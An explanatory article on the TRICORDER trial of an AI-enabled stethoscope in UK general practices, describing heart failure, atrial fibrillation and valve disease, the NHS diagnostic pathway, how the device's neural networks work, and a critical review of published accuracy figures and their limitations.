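# The TRICORDER trial of an AI stethoscope for detecting heart disease in general practice

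## Heart failure, atrial fibrillation and valve disease in general practice

TRICORDER was a randomised trial of a digital stethoscope that sends its recordings to artificial intelligence (AI) algorithms designed to detect heart failure, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. It involved 205 UK general practices, the local surgeries where most people first see a doctor. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) reported as their main result that practices with the device diagnosed no more heart failure over 12 months than practices without it. However, patients whom clinicians examined with the device received diagnoses more often than similar patients elsewhere.

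General practitioners (GPs) in the National Health Service (NHS) see many patients with heart disease, sometimes for years, before anyone diagnoses them. This long-standing complaint motivated the trial.

### The three diseases

Heart failure is a condition in which the heart cannot pump or fill well enough to meet the body's needs. Fluid builds up in the lungs and legs, and the usual symptoms are breathlessness, swollen ankles and tiredness. Almost 1 million people in the UK have a diagnosis, and their average age at diagnosis is 76, according to *Chronic heart failure in adults* (2018, last updated September 2025), a guideline for the NHS from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE).

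None of the symptoms is unique to heart failure. A breathless 76-year-old may have lung disease, heart disease or both. In *Health inequalities and trends in heart failure diagnosis in primary care*, Lawson, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied the records of 412,173 people in England newly diagnosed with heart failure and found that one in five also had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition that causes similar breathlessness.

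Doctors classify heart failure by ejection fraction, the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that is pushed out with each beat. If the chamber holds 120 millilitres when full and pushes out 72, the ejection fraction is 60%, which is normal. A patient with symptoms and an ejection fraction of 40% or below has heart failure with reduced ejection fraction. This type accounts for about half of cases, according to *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence* (Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues, 2022). Many of the other patients have a heart that squeezes well enough but is too stiff to fill properly. A normal ejection fraction therefore does not rule out heart failure, and some people have a low ejection fraction without any symptoms.

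The case for diagnosing heart failure early rests mostly on drugs, which patients can't start until the condition is found. For heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, NICE now recommends four kinds: an ACE inhibitor, a beta-blocker, a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist and an SGLT2 inhibitor. Doctors used to add such drugs one at a time, but NICE now favours starting several early because evidence shows that each class improves symptoms and prognosis soon after a patient begins it. NICE estimated in its announcement of the draft, *Updated guideline to increase access to treatments for early-stage chronic heart failure*, that the new drug recommendations could prevent about 3,000 deaths and 5,500 hospital admissions a year in England, with some patients getting medicines up to a year sooner. This projection concerns treatment after diagnosis.

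Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm in which the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting. Blood can pool and clot there, and a clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. Some people feel palpitations or get tired and breathless, while others have no symptoms. Anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting, lower the risk of stroke, so there is good reason to find the condition before a first stroke. The benefit of screening people who feel well is less certain. The trial's published protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), describes the evidence that screening programmes reduce strokes and deaths as mixed.

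Valve disease is a narrowing or leaking of one or more heart valves, which normally keep blood moving in one direction. It can cause no symptoms for years and then lead to breathlessness, chest pain or fainting. Drugs may ease the symptoms, but a badly damaged valve needs repair or replacement. If this is done too late, the heart may not recover its strength after the prolonged strain.

The three diseases often occur together, which is one reason to look for them at the same time. A failing valve can cause heart failure. Of the patients Lawson and colleagues studied, 39% already had atrial fibrillation when their heart failure was diagnosed.

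### The NHS route to a heart failure diagnosis

A GP cannot establish whether a patient has heart failure from any single step in the consulting room. NICE sets out a sequence of steps, which starts only if the GP suspects the condition. The GP takes a history, examines the patient and, if heart failure seems possible, orders a blood test for NT-proBNP, a marker that rises when the heart is under strain. Some practices take the blood themselves and others send the patient to a hospital. The next step depends on how the result compares with the thresholds below, which date from 2018 and which NICE did not change in its 2025 update.

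| NT-proBNP, nanograms per litre | What NICE recommends |
|---|---|
| More than 2,000 | Urgent referral, with specialist assessment and an echocardiogram within 2 weeks |
| 400 to 2,000 | Referral, with specialist assessment and an echocardiogram within 6 weeks |
| Less than 400 | Heart failure is less likely; the GP reviews other causes and consults a specialist if the worry persists |

NICE's *Quality statement 2* (2011) measures the wait from referral, so the target excludes the months or years before anyone suspected a problem.

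Factors other than heart failure affect the NT-proBNP blood test. Obesity and several common heart drugs lower NT-proBNP, and levels also tend to be lower in people of African or African-Caribbean background. Kidney disease, lung disease, diabetes and sepsis can all raise it in someone without heart failure. The level also does not show which type of heart failure a patient has.

To be diagnosed with heart failure, a patient needs an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. It shows the ejection fraction, how well the main chamber relaxes between beats, and the state of the valves, so the same scan can confirm valve disease. NICE also calls for an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which will show atrial fibrillation if it is present during the recording. A specialist, usually a consultant cardiologist with extra training in heart failure, makes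 the diagnosis. The specialist's team should then offer the patient an extended first consultation and, if possible, a second within two weeks.

Few patients complete the pathway on schedule. In the trial's protocol, Kelshiker and colleagues say that only 10% do so "to time and target", but they cite no source. Two years earlier, much the same team had given a figure of 4% in *Survival and health economic outcomes in heart failure diagnosed at hospital admission* (Bachtiger, Kelshiker and colleagues, 2023). The difference is hard to interpret, and neither figure is a new measurement.

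The records that Lawson and colleagues analysed provide stronger evidence. Among people diagnosed with heart failure between 2015 and 2019, 80,824 had previously had a symptom recorded by their GP or been prescribed a loop diuretic, a drug that clears excess fluid. In the six months before diagnosis, 12.5% of them had an NT-proBNP or similar blood test in their GP records, 19.8% had an echocardiogram and 34.4% had a specialist referral, while 52.3% had none of the three. Hospital scans do not always reach the GP's records, so the true figures may be somewhat better.

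The median time from the first possible sign to the diagnosis was 35 months. Not all of that time was avoidable delay, since breathlessness and tiredness have many causes and some of the early visits surely had nothing to do with the heart. Such visits less easily explain the differences between groups. Among patients taking loop diuretics, women waited a median of 26 months for a diagnosis and men waited 13.

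Access to tests also depends on where a patient lives. Lawson and colleagues estimated that about half of the variation in who got the blood test was between practices, and closer to three quarters for echocardiograms. The GP magazine Pulse reported in *Compulsory NT-proBNP test before heart failure referral 'would boost care'* that most community diagnostic centres, which carry out NHS tests outside the main hospitals, do not offer NT-proBNP testing. Its source was the Alliance for Heart Failure, a coalition of charities and expert groups that wants the test made compulsory before referral. A device that prompts a GP to suspect heart failure can help with the first step of the pathway, but it does not make the blood test available or shorten the wait for a scan.

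### Diagnosis in hospital

To justify the trial, the investigators most often cited the share of new heart failure diagnoses made only after an emergency hospital admission. Kelshiker and colleagues put this share at 70–80% in the protocol and wrote that most of these patients had already been to a GP. At the launch, Nicholas Peters, the trial's senior investigator, called it "an unacceptable 80%" (O'Hare, *AI stethoscope rolled out to 100 GP clinics*, Imperial College London).

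The number comes from English records from 2010 to 2013, in which 79% of diagnoses first appeared in hospital. Later studies give lower figures, and much of the gap comes from differences in what researchers count. Bachtiger and colleagues found 68% in North West London for 2015 to 2020, but they included planned admissions, so a patient who went in for a routine operation and left with heart failure on the discharge record counted as a hospital diagnosis. Heart failure was the main diagnosis in only a fifth of their hospital cases. Lawson and colleagues counted only unplanned admissions and found 46.8% for 2015 to 2019; they suspect that gaps in GP data inflated the older figure. *Diagnostic tests, drug prescriptions, and follow-up patterns after incident heart failure* reports 56% in an earlier UK cohort of 93,074 patients.

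About half is therefore a better estimate for England than four in five. That is still a large share, up from 34% in the early 2000s. GPs could not have caught all of these cases earlier. A heart attack can cause heart failure within hours, and Bachtiger and colleagues point out that such cases should not be counted as missed opportunities.

Patients whose heart failure is diagnosed in hospital have worse survival. In the UK cohort of *Trends in survival after a diagnosis of heart failure*, 52% of people who were not admitted to hospital around the time of diagnosis were alive five years later, compared with 37% of those who were. Lawson and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and many more factors, and still found that hospital diagnosis was associated with about two and a half times the risk of death within a year.

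Earlier diagnosis would probably prevent less of this than the raw gap suggests. The sickest people end up in hospital, and statistical adjustment removes only the recorded differences between patients. Earlier diagnosis also lengthens measured survival by starting the count sooner, whether or not the patient lives any longer. When Bachtiger and colleagues matched hospital patients with similar patients from the community, the community group had a 22% lower death rate over the first two years and cost the NHS about £2,500 less per patient, but by six years the two groups had nearly converged. What the drugs can do is a sound reason to want earlier diagnosis, but these comparisons cannot show how many lives it would save.

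### What a GP can hear

Some of what the AI stethoscope looks for is audible through an ordinary one. Atrial fibrillation produces an irregular beat, which is also very obvious from the pulse, according to StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog that covered the trial. But atrial fibrillation can come and go, so a patient may have a regular pulse on the day of the appointment. An irregular pulse also has other causes, and the GP needs an ECG to tell them apart.

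Valve disease often produces a murmur, the whooshing sound of turbulent blood flow. A murmur gives a GP reason to suspect valve disease, but many murmurs are harmless, and the sound does not reliably show how severe the disease is.

Heart failure is the hardest of the three to hear. A GP may catch an extra heart sound after the usual two, or a crackling at the base of the lungs where fluid has collected, but a weakened heart can also sound normal, and no one can judge ejection fraction by ear. In their review *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and Speranza-Sánchez (2026) add that listening has limited sensitivity and that different doctors hear different things in the same chest.

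Patrik Bächtiger and Mihir Kelshiker, who worked on the trial with Peters, argued at its launch that GPs "have no accurate, easy-to-use tools to quickly check for heart failure". Lawson and colleagues, however, describe natriuretic peptide tests, which include NT-proBNP, as sensitive, cost-effective and widely available, but underused. The blood test works well once a GP thinks of ordering it, but it requires a blood sample and a wait, while the stethoscope gives a result during the appointment. But if the real obstacle is that busy GPs do not act on the signs they already have, another sign may not help much.

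### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Three measures describe how well such a test performs. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who have the disease, and it matters most to a GP looking at a positive result.

Suppose clinicians test 1,000 people, of whom 100 have an ejection fraction of 40% or lower. Bachtiger and colleagues found roughly this proportion in 2022 among people attending London clinics for heart scans. If the test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 70%, close to what they measured with the AI stethoscope held at its best single position on the chest, it will flag 85 of the 100 people with a low ejection fraction and miss 15. It will correctly clear 630 of the other 900 people and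 wrongly flag 270. Of the 355 positive results, 85 will be correct, which is a positive predictive value of 24%.

In a group where only 20 people in 1,000 have a low ejection fraction, the same test flags 17 of those 20, along with 294 people who do not have one. The sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, but the positive predictive value falls to about 5%. For every patient correctly identified, about 17 others face a blood test or a scan to rule the problem out.

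## How the stethoscope turns a 15-second recording into three results

These calculations and the trial both use the Eko DUO, a stethoscope made by the Californian company Eko Health. Its chest piece contains a microphone and two steel electrodes about 5 centimetres apart, so it can record heart sounds and a simple ECG at the same time. Kelshiker and colleagues describe it in the protocol as a replacement for the clinician's usual stethoscope. Unlike an ordinary stethoscope, it carries no sound until someone switches it on, according to Eko's *Best Practices for Audio and ECG Quality with the DUO*.

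### One examination

The clinician turns on the stethoscope, opens Eko's app on a smartphone and checks that the two have connected over Bluetooth. The clinician then presses the chest piece against bare skin at the upper left edge of the breastbone, with the electrodes on a diagonal. Doctors call this the pulmonary position because they listen to the pulmonary valve there. In their 2022 study, Bachtiger and colleagues tried five positions and got a usable ECG most often at this one, in 979 of 1,050 patients. At the aortic position, on the other side of the breastbone, they got a usable ECG in 846 patients.

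The clinician double-clicks the stethoscope's button to start the recording. For 15 seconds the device samples the ECG 500 times a second and the sound 4,000 times a second. It streams both to the phone, where the clinician can watch the ECG and the phonocardiogram, a digital recording of the heart sounds, as moving traces. The phone then sends the recording over Wi-Fi or mobile data to Eko's servers, where the algorithms run and return their results to the app.

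In the trial, the stethoscope gave three yes-or-no results, for an ejection fraction of 40% or lower, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. The clinician decided what to do about them, and a summary of the local NHS guideline was fixed beside the stethoscope in each consulting room. The system was not connected to the electronic health record, the software in which a practice keeps patients' notes, but the investigators listed this as a possible later improvement.

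### A weak heart in a normal-looking ECG

The heart muscle that pumps blood also conducts the electrical signal, which an ECG measures as voltage, so damage can affect both the pumping and the ECG. Scarred or stretched muscle tends to conduct more slowly, which widens the QRS complex, the sharp spike that accompanies each contraction of the main chambers. Damage can also change the T wave, the gentler bump that follows as the muscle resets. No single feature of the ECG gives the ejection fraction, and in many patients these changes are too slight for a doctor to call the ECG abnormal.

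The algorithm that looks for them is a convolutional neural network, a type of program widely used to recognise images. The version that Bachtiger and colleagues tested analyses the first 10 seconds of the ECG as a row of 5,000 numbers. The network's first layer slides a set of short filters along this row. Each filter is a handful of numbers, called weights. At every step the program multiplies the weights by the ECG values beneath them and adds up the results, so the total is high wherever the ECG matches the filter's shape. One filter might match a steep upstroke and another a flat stretch.

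The next layer applies new filters to the output of the first. These can match combinations, such as a broad spike followed by a shallow T wave. After several more layers, the program reduces the output to one score between 0 and 1.

The program learns its filters from examples instead of using ones designed by hand. Its weights start out as more or less random numbers, and it scores ECGs from patients whose ejection fraction doctors have already measured by echocardiogram. After each batch, a standard procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the scores more accurate. In *Automated detection of low ejection fraction from a one-lead electrocardiogram*, Attia, Dugan and colleagues (2022) report training the stethoscope's network on data from 35,970 patients at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Of these patients, 3,894 had an ejection fraction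 of 40% or lower. The researchers used data from another 8,989 patients to check the result.

A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Bachtiger and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.44 and 0.341 on the same recordings; the lower one detects more weak hearts but produces more false alarms. With only a yes or a no, a clinician can't tell a score just over the threshold from one close to 1. Bachtiger and colleagues considered showing the score itself, which would let clinicians set their own threshold, but thought this might suit non-specialists less well.

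They could not say which features of an ECG led to a positive result. *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction* (2024) gives a partial answer for networks of this kind. The researchers took 40,994 hospital ECGs with matching echocardiograms and built a simple formula from five standard measurements:

- the heart rate
- the width of the QRS complex
- the depth of its downward part
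- the height of the T wave
- the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave

Given one patient with an ejection fraction below 35% and one without, the formula scored the first patient higher 86% of the time. A deep neural network did so 94% of the time.

Much of the information is therefore in features that a cardiologist could measure with a ruler, although cardiologists don't normally add up five values that each look nearly normal. The review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (2026) overstates the difficulty when it describes this as information that a human reader cannot extract from the ECG.

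The network's mistakes also suggest that it relies on familiar ECG features. *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope* (Guo, Pressman and colleagues, 2025) examined 543 patients whom a newer version of the network had wrongly flagged. Almost half had a wide QRS complex, compared with 13% of the patients it had correctly cleared. A pacemaker or a fault in the heart's electrical conduction can widen the complex in someone whose heart still pumps adequately.

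### From 12 leads to one

The Mayo Clinic first built its network for the standard hospital ECG, which has 12 leads. A lead is a view of the heart's electrical activity from one direction. The hospital machine gets its 12 views from ten electrodes on the chest and limbs. The stethoscope gets one view, and its direction depends on how the clinician holds the device.

Adapting the network was fairly simple because the original already processed each lead separately in every layer except one, which combined them. Attia and colleagues removed that layer and retrained the network on the same patients, treating each lead as a separate ECG. Each hospital ECG therefore supplied 12 training examples, all paired with the same ejection fraction. The examples were not labelled by lead, so training favoured signs of a weak heart that show up from many angles.

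They also had to allow for differences in how people hold a stethoscope. The height of the trace varies with where the stethoscope is placed on the chest, so they rescaled every ECG to the same maximum height. Turning the electrodes round flips the trace upside down, so they ran each ECG through the network twice, once as recorded and once inverted, and averaged the two scores.

These changes make the network more tolerant of imprecise placement, but with only one lead, it can't compare the same heartbeat from different sides. Rescaling also removes the absolute voltage, which can itself be a sign of heart disease.

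The version that Guo and colleagues tested also uses heart sounds. It averages the scores of three networks, one for the ECG, one for the sound and one for both together. They developed it using 18,999 paired recordings from 1,852 patients who had also had echocardiograms. The sound network was less accurate by itself than the ECG network, but combining them worked better than using the ECG alone. Nine of the paper's 17 authors worked for Eko. Kelshiker and colleagues do not specify in the trial's abstract which version the practices had.

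Both versions check only for a low ejection fraction, so they are not designed to find heart failure in patients whose ejection fraction is normal. In the tool's user manual, Eko (2024) warns clinicians not to use a negative result to rule out further tests.

This matters because the trial counted new diagnoses of every type of heart failure. Kelshiker and colleagues gave several reasons for this in the protocol, including that GP records often don't reliably distinguish the types and that taking part might lead clinicians to find more heart failure of all kinds. But only about half of patients with heart failure have a low ejection fraction, so even a perfect algorithm could directly detect only about half of the cases in that count.

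### Atrial fibrillation

The second algorithm is also a neural network and uses only the ECG, according to Innolitics, a firm that republishes US regulatory filings for medical software. It classifies the rhythm as normal or as atrial fibrillation. In atrial fibrillation, the gaps between beats vary irregularly and the ECG lacks P waves, the small bumps that the upper chambers normally produce before each QRS complex. One lead is usually enough to show these changes. At 60 to 80 beats a minute, a 15-second recording contains 15 to 20 beats.

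A doctor used to reading ECGs could often make the same diagnosis from the trace on the phone. No separate scan shows whether a patient was in atrial fibrillation, so developers normally train such a network using an expert's reading of the ECG as the reference. Innolitics' *Eko Analysis Software* lists 732 test recordings from 139 patients for this algorithm but does not describe its training data.

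The main limit is that atrial fibrillation can come and go, so a 15-second recording may miss it. Someone who spends two hours a day in atrial fibrillation has a 1 in 12 chance of being in it at a random moment. Other researchers have trained networks to look for signs of past or future atrial fibrillation in an ECG with a normal rhythm, but Eko's algorithm classifies only the rhythm in the recording. Eko's *DUO User Manual* also warns that the device does not detect every change in heart rhythm, so a negative result doesn't guarantee a healthy rhythm.

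### Murmurs and silent valve disease

The third algorithm uses only the heart sounds. It detects murmurs, although the trial's investigators describe its result as the presence or absence of valve disease. A later version classifies recordings as having no murmur, an innocent murmur or a structural murmur, which suggests a problem with the heart. According to Innolitics' *Eko Murmur Analysis Software (EMAS)*, Eko checked the software on 2,380 recordings from 615 people, using cardiologists' notes on the sounds and echocardiograms.

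A murmur is indirect evidence of valve disease. The narrowed or leaking valve must make a sound that reaches the microphone, and the algorithm must then classify it correctly. Moderate leaks often produce only faint murmurs. Even a severely narrowed valve can be quiet if the heart is too weak to push much blood through it, which is a particular problem for a device that also looks for weak hearts.

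In *Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening*, McDonald, Gales and colleagues (2026) set out to avoid the intermediate step. They argue that earlier murmur detectors learned to reproduce a cardiologist's judgement of the sound, so they are unlikely to outperform the cardiologist and will give a confident negative result when a diseased valve makes no audible murmur.

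They instead trained a network to predict the result of an echocardiogram. They collected 6,479 sound recordings from 1,767 patients who had all had this scan, and counted valve disease as significant if a valve was at least mildly narrowed or at least moderately leaky. By that definition, 793 patients had significant valve disease. The team first trained the network on public collections of murmurs, then refined it with the new recordings and scan results. In principle, it can pick up patterns that no doctor listens for. Three of the TRICORDER investigators, Bächtiger, Kelshiker and Peters, co-wrote the paper, but the trial did not use this network.

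McDonald and colleagues recorded at four positions on the chest, trained a separate network for each and used the highest score. This let them test how much the position matters. The table shows what share of patients with each significant valve problem the networks detected, with specificity held at 82%.

| Valve problem | Pulmonary position only | Aortic, mitral and tricuspid positions |
|---|---|---|
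| Narrowed aortic valve | 68% | 93% |
| Leaking mitral valve | 60% | 80% |
| Leaking tricuspid valve | 40% | 60% |
| Leaking aortic valve | 30% | 51% |

The TRICORDER protocol recommends holding the stethoscope at the pulmonary position because it gives the best results for ejection fraction. This position seems to be a poor compromise for detecting valve disease. The figures for valve disease come from a different algorithm and cannot be applied directly to Eko's, but no algorithm can detect a murmur that did not reach the microphone.

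The network still had trouble detecting quiet disease, even though it was trained on echocardiograms. In the test group, it detected 98% of severely narrowed aortic valves and 94% of severe mitral leaks, though only 17 patients had such leaks. It detected 75% of moderate mitral leaks in the test group but only 50% in a larger set of 176 patients used for training. The team assessed that set by cross-validation, scoring each patient with a network that had not trained on them.

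McDonald and colleagues also compare their results with three earlier studies, in which murmur detectors found between 56% and 66% of the more serious mitral leaks. In their own larger set, the new method found about 60% of the moderate and severe cases combined. The comparison is rough because the studies defined serious leaks differently and set different thresholds, but it gives little reason to think that the new method is better at finding them. Eko's newer software, which FDA (2025) cleared after the trial had begun, uses a different type of neural network but still classifies murmurs.

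### When the recording fails

A separate network checks the quality of the recording before the low ejection fraction tool gives a result. If the ECG is too noisy, the app displays "Poor ECG signal" and gives no result. If only the sound is poor, the newer version uses the ECG alone and suggests repeating the test. A failed recording is not a negative result, so the clinician has to record again or proceed without a result from the tool.

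In one research study, Bachtiger and colleagues, who allowed one attempt at each position, could not use 7% of ECGs from the pulmonary position. In another, Guo and colleagues lost about 9%. These were planned recordings by trained people, so a GP fitting the test into an ordinary appointment might well lose more.

Chest hair, dry skin and body fat can weaken the contact between the electrodes and the skin. In its manual for the DUO, Eko suggests washing the skin, removing hair, rubbing the area vigorously or applying gel, all of which take longer than the recording. The clinician can also spoil the sound by moving their hand. Charging the phone during the examination interferes with the ECG. Eko also recommends keeping the stethoscope at least 2 metres from a Wi-Fi router.

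The same manual tells clinicians not to use the device on patients with pacemakers, but both research teams included them. In the London study, 15% of people with a low ejection fraction had a pacemaker, compared with 5% of the others. Following the manual would exclude some of the people most likely to have a weak heart, although many of them will already be under a cardiologist's care.

Connections can fail at two points. The first is the Bluetooth link between the stethoscope and the phone, which has a shorter range when walls, furniture or people are in the way. During the trial's setup, the team paired every clinician's phone with every stethoscope in the practice, so a practice with six clinicians and five stethoscopes needed 30 pairings. A clinician who arrived later or changed phones would have to install the app, log in and pair the new phone. The stethoscope also switches itself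 off after five minutes without use and does not work while charging.

The second is the internet connection. Without one, the app can still display the traces, but it can't save the recording or get results from the algorithms. At the sampling rates above, 15 seconds of ECG and sound come to only about 135 kilobytes, which would take well under a second to send at the upload speed Eko recommends. A room with no signal is therefore a bigger problem than a slow connection. Kelshiker and colleagues excluded practices whose consulting rooms had poor Wi-Fi or mobile reception, so the trial could not test how well the system works in them.

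## How accurate the three algorithms are

When the device gets a usable recording, the low ejection fraction algorithm flags about four in five people who have the condition, and wrongly flags between a fifth and a third of those who don't. Eko's own tests of the atrial fibrillation algorithm gave better results, but included few patients. For valve disease, sensitivity ranges from 39% to 92%, and much of that gap is probably because research teams defined a case differently.

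### Low ejection fraction

Bachtiger and colleagues, who were independent of Eko and the Mayo Clinic, tested the one-lead network in London between February and May 2021. They recruited 1,050 adults attending seven NHS hospitals and community centres for an echocardiogram. They recorded each patient's ECG within 24 hours of the scan, without knowing the scan result, and compared the network's output with the measured ejection fraction. For recordings taken at the pulmonary position, the network had a sensitivity of 84.8%, a specificity of 69.5% and an area under the curve of 0.85.

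The area under the curve measures how well a score separates two groups across all thresholds. Researchers plot a point for each threshold, with the share of unaffected people wrongly flagged on the horizontal axis and the sensitivity on the vertical axis, and join the points into a curve. A score no better than chance gives a diagonal line and an area of 0.5, and a perfect score gives an area of 1. The area is also the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a low ejection fraction will score higher than a randomly chosen patient without one. In London, the network ranked such pairs correctly 85% of the time.

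The simple five-measurement formula described earlier scored 0.86 on the same measure. The network therefore did about as well with one lead as the formula did with a full hospital ECG, although the formula was tested in different patients, to detect ejection fractions below 35%.

When a GP sees only a yes or a no, the test's accuracy is that of a single point on the curve, set by the chosen threshold. Bachtiger and colleagues tried two thresholds. The lower one gave the figures above. With the higher one, sensitivity fell to 71.7% and specificity rose to 86.5%. The team chose both thresholds using the same recordings on which they then measured accuracy, which tends to make a test look slightly better than it is.

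Combining two recordings, one from the pulmonary position and one with the patient's thumbs on the electrodes, gave better results. A statistical model that weighed both scores had a sensitivity of 91.9% and a specificity of 80.2%. But only 37 of the patients used to test this model had a low ejection fraction, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 98%. Clinicians in the trial were asked to take only one recording.

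The largest study is American and tested the newer version of the algorithm, which also uses heart sounds. Guo and colleagues enrolled outpatients from four health networks who were having an echocardiogram within a week, for any reason. They analysed data from 2,960 adults with a median age of 66. They had set the threshold beforehand on separate data, so this is a fairer test than the London one. The area under the curve was again 0.85, with a sensitivity of 77.5% and a specificity of 78.3%. The table shows the patient counts, some of which are calculated from the published percentages.

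| Result from the stethoscope | Ejection fraction 40% or lower | Ejection fraction above 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 138 | 543 |
| Negative | 40 | 1,963 |
| No result, because of a poor ECG | 32 | 244 |
| All patients | 210 | 2,750 |

Of the 681 positive results, 138 were correct, a positive predictive value of 20.3%. The negative predictive value, the share of people with a negative result who don't have the condition, was 98.0%. About 93% of all patients who got a result had an ejection fraction above 40%, so declaring everyone clear without using the stethoscope would have been right almost as often.

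The sensitivity of 77.5% leaves out patients whose ECG the software could not use, and these failures were more common in people with a low ejection fraction (15%) than in the others (9%). The stethoscope flagged 138 of all 210 patients with a low ejection fraction, or about two thirds. The study used a single recording, whereas in practice a clinician could try again.

About a quarter of the 543 false positives were in patients with an ejection fraction between 41% and 49%, which is below normal but above the study's cut-off. In London, Bachtiger and colleagues also found that the network flagged more people in roughly this range (43%) than people with a normal ejection fraction (26%). Echocardiogram measurements also vary between readers. When two readers independently measured 194 of the American scans, their agreement scored 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

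The algorithm for low ejection fraction was much more likely to give a false positive in patients whose ECG was abnormal for another reason. Specificity fell to 28% in people with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. It was 41% in people with pacemakers and 50% in those with permanent atrial fibrillation. The last figure comes from only 74 patients, but it matters because the device checks for both conditions at once, and a positive result for low ejection fraction is weaker evidence when the patient is also in atrial fibrillation. Sensitivity was somewhat lower in women than in men, and in Black patients than in White patients, but the groups with a low ejection fraction were too small to show whether these differences were real.

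Guo and colleagues also checked how much the recording adds to what a doctor already knows. A model using only simple clinical facts, such as age and sex, had an area under the curve of 0.71. The stethoscope alone reached 0.85, and the two together reached 0.87. So the recording gives the algorithm useful information beyond whether a patient is older, male or has a pacemaker.

The product that American regulators cleared in March 2024 has similar figures, with a sensitivity of 74.7% and a specificity of 77.5%, based on 3,456 ECGs (Abbaoui, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues, 2026, *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart*).

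### Atrial fibrillation

The published figures for atrial fibrillation come from Eko's submissions to the US regulator. In the 2020 submission, according to Innolitics, the algorithm detected atrial fibrillation in every recording that had it (100% sensitivity) and correctly classified 96.2% of the other recordings as not having it. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 93.8% to 100%. The width of this interval suggests that the test included only about 60 recordings of atrial fibrillation. Some of those probably came from the same people, since all 732 recordings in the test came from 139 patients.

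A newer version scored slightly lower on a larger group. Innolitics' *Eko Foundation Analysis Software with Transformers (EFAST)* gives a sensitivity of 94.7% and a specificity of 94.1% in 1,256 recordings from 314 people. The software didn't necessarily get worse, because the recordings were different.

These percentages measure how accurately the software identifies the rhythm in a given recording. Because atrial fibrillation can come and go, the device would detect fewer than 95% of people with the condition in a single visit. Finding out how many fewer would require monitoring the same patients for longer.

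### Valve disease

An Eko press release, republished by DOTmed, describes the trial's valve algorithm as detecting structural murmurs. The company's EMAS software also does this, but the evidence on it conflicts.

EMAS did well on Eko's own test recordings, with a sensitivity of 85.8% and a specificity of 84.5%, according to the FDA summary of the newer software. The newer software scored 83.4% and 86.0%. But this was a favourable test. About half of the good-quality recordings contained a structural murmur, and Eko left out 259 of the 2,460 recordings, presumably the hard ones, because the cardiologists could not agree on them. More than a quarter of the 615 people were children, and Eko made the recordings with models of its stethoscope other than the DUO.

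An outside team found much lower sensitivity than Eko had. *External evaluation of a commercial artificial intelligence-augmented digital auscultation platform* (Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues, 2025) tested EMAS on recordings from 1,029 people who were about to have an echocardiogram at one academic medical centre. Sensitivity was only 39.3%, though specificity was 82.3%, close to Eko's figure. The team concluded that the software could help diagnose particular valve problems but was of limited use for screening.

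The two results differ partly because the studies tested different things. Eko tested whether the software could recognise murmurs that cardiologists had heard and a scan had linked to heart disease. Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues tested whether it could detect valve disease, which often makes no clear sound. Their overall figure also seems to include milder disease, since the software did better on moderate-to-severe and severe cases. Among these cases, it detected 88.9% of narrowed aortic valves and 75.0% of leaking aortic valves, but only 63.3% of leaking mitral valves and 62.5% of narrowed mitral valves.

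The way the researchers counted may also have lowered the overall sensitivity. They recorded at four positions on each chest. They probably scored each recording separately, since the confidence interval (37.2% to 41.3%) is too narrow for a count of a few hundred patients. If so, a murmur that the software caught at one position and missed at the other three would count as one success and three failures. That would understate the sensitivity for a clinician who listens all over the chest, but it would be a fair measure for one who follows the trial's instructions and records at a single position.

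Only one of the valve studies compared the AI directly with clinicians using ordinary stethoscopes. *Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening* (2026) reports on 357 Americans aged 50 or over with risk factors for heart disease. Primary care clinicians listened to each patient, and study coordinators recorded them with the digital stethoscope. The AI had a sensitivity of 92.3%, against 46.2% for the clinicians. Its specificity was lower, at 86.9% against 95.6%, so it raised about three times as many false alarms.

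The European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced this as a doubling of sensitivity "in a real-world clinical setting". The study took place in primary care, which makes it more relevant to TRICORDER than most. But only 13 patients had audible valve disease, as Dannii Dougherty of the National Heart Foundation of Australia told Hinze in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*. The AI found 12 of them and the clinicians 6. With so few cases, the AI's measured sensitivity of 92.3% is compatible with a true value as low as about 64%.

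Dougherty also pointed out that trained coordinators used the AI stethoscope, so the study doesn't show how well GPs would do with it. The AI may have done better partly because the coordinators only had to focus on getting a good recording. Several authors were current or former Eko employees, and HealthDay's *AI-Enabled Stethoscope Detects More Valvular Heart Disease Cases* identifies the senior author, Rosalie McDonough, as working for the company.

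The reference standard also made the AI look more accurate. It combined the echocardiogram with experts' notes on whether a murmur was audible, so patients with valve disease but no audible murmur seem not to have counted as missed cases. This probably explains much of the gap between 92.3% and the 39.3% that Roquemen-Echeverri and colleagues found.

Estimates of doctors' accuracy with ordinary stethoscopes vary widely. The review *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* gives GPs a sensitivity of 44% for significant valve disease, similar to that of the American clinicians, but a specificity of only 69%. Abbaoui and colleagues cite a systematic review in which the sensitivity of listening for murmurs ranged from 16% to 91%. How much the AI improves accuracy will therefore depend a great deal on the skill of the doctor it is compared with.

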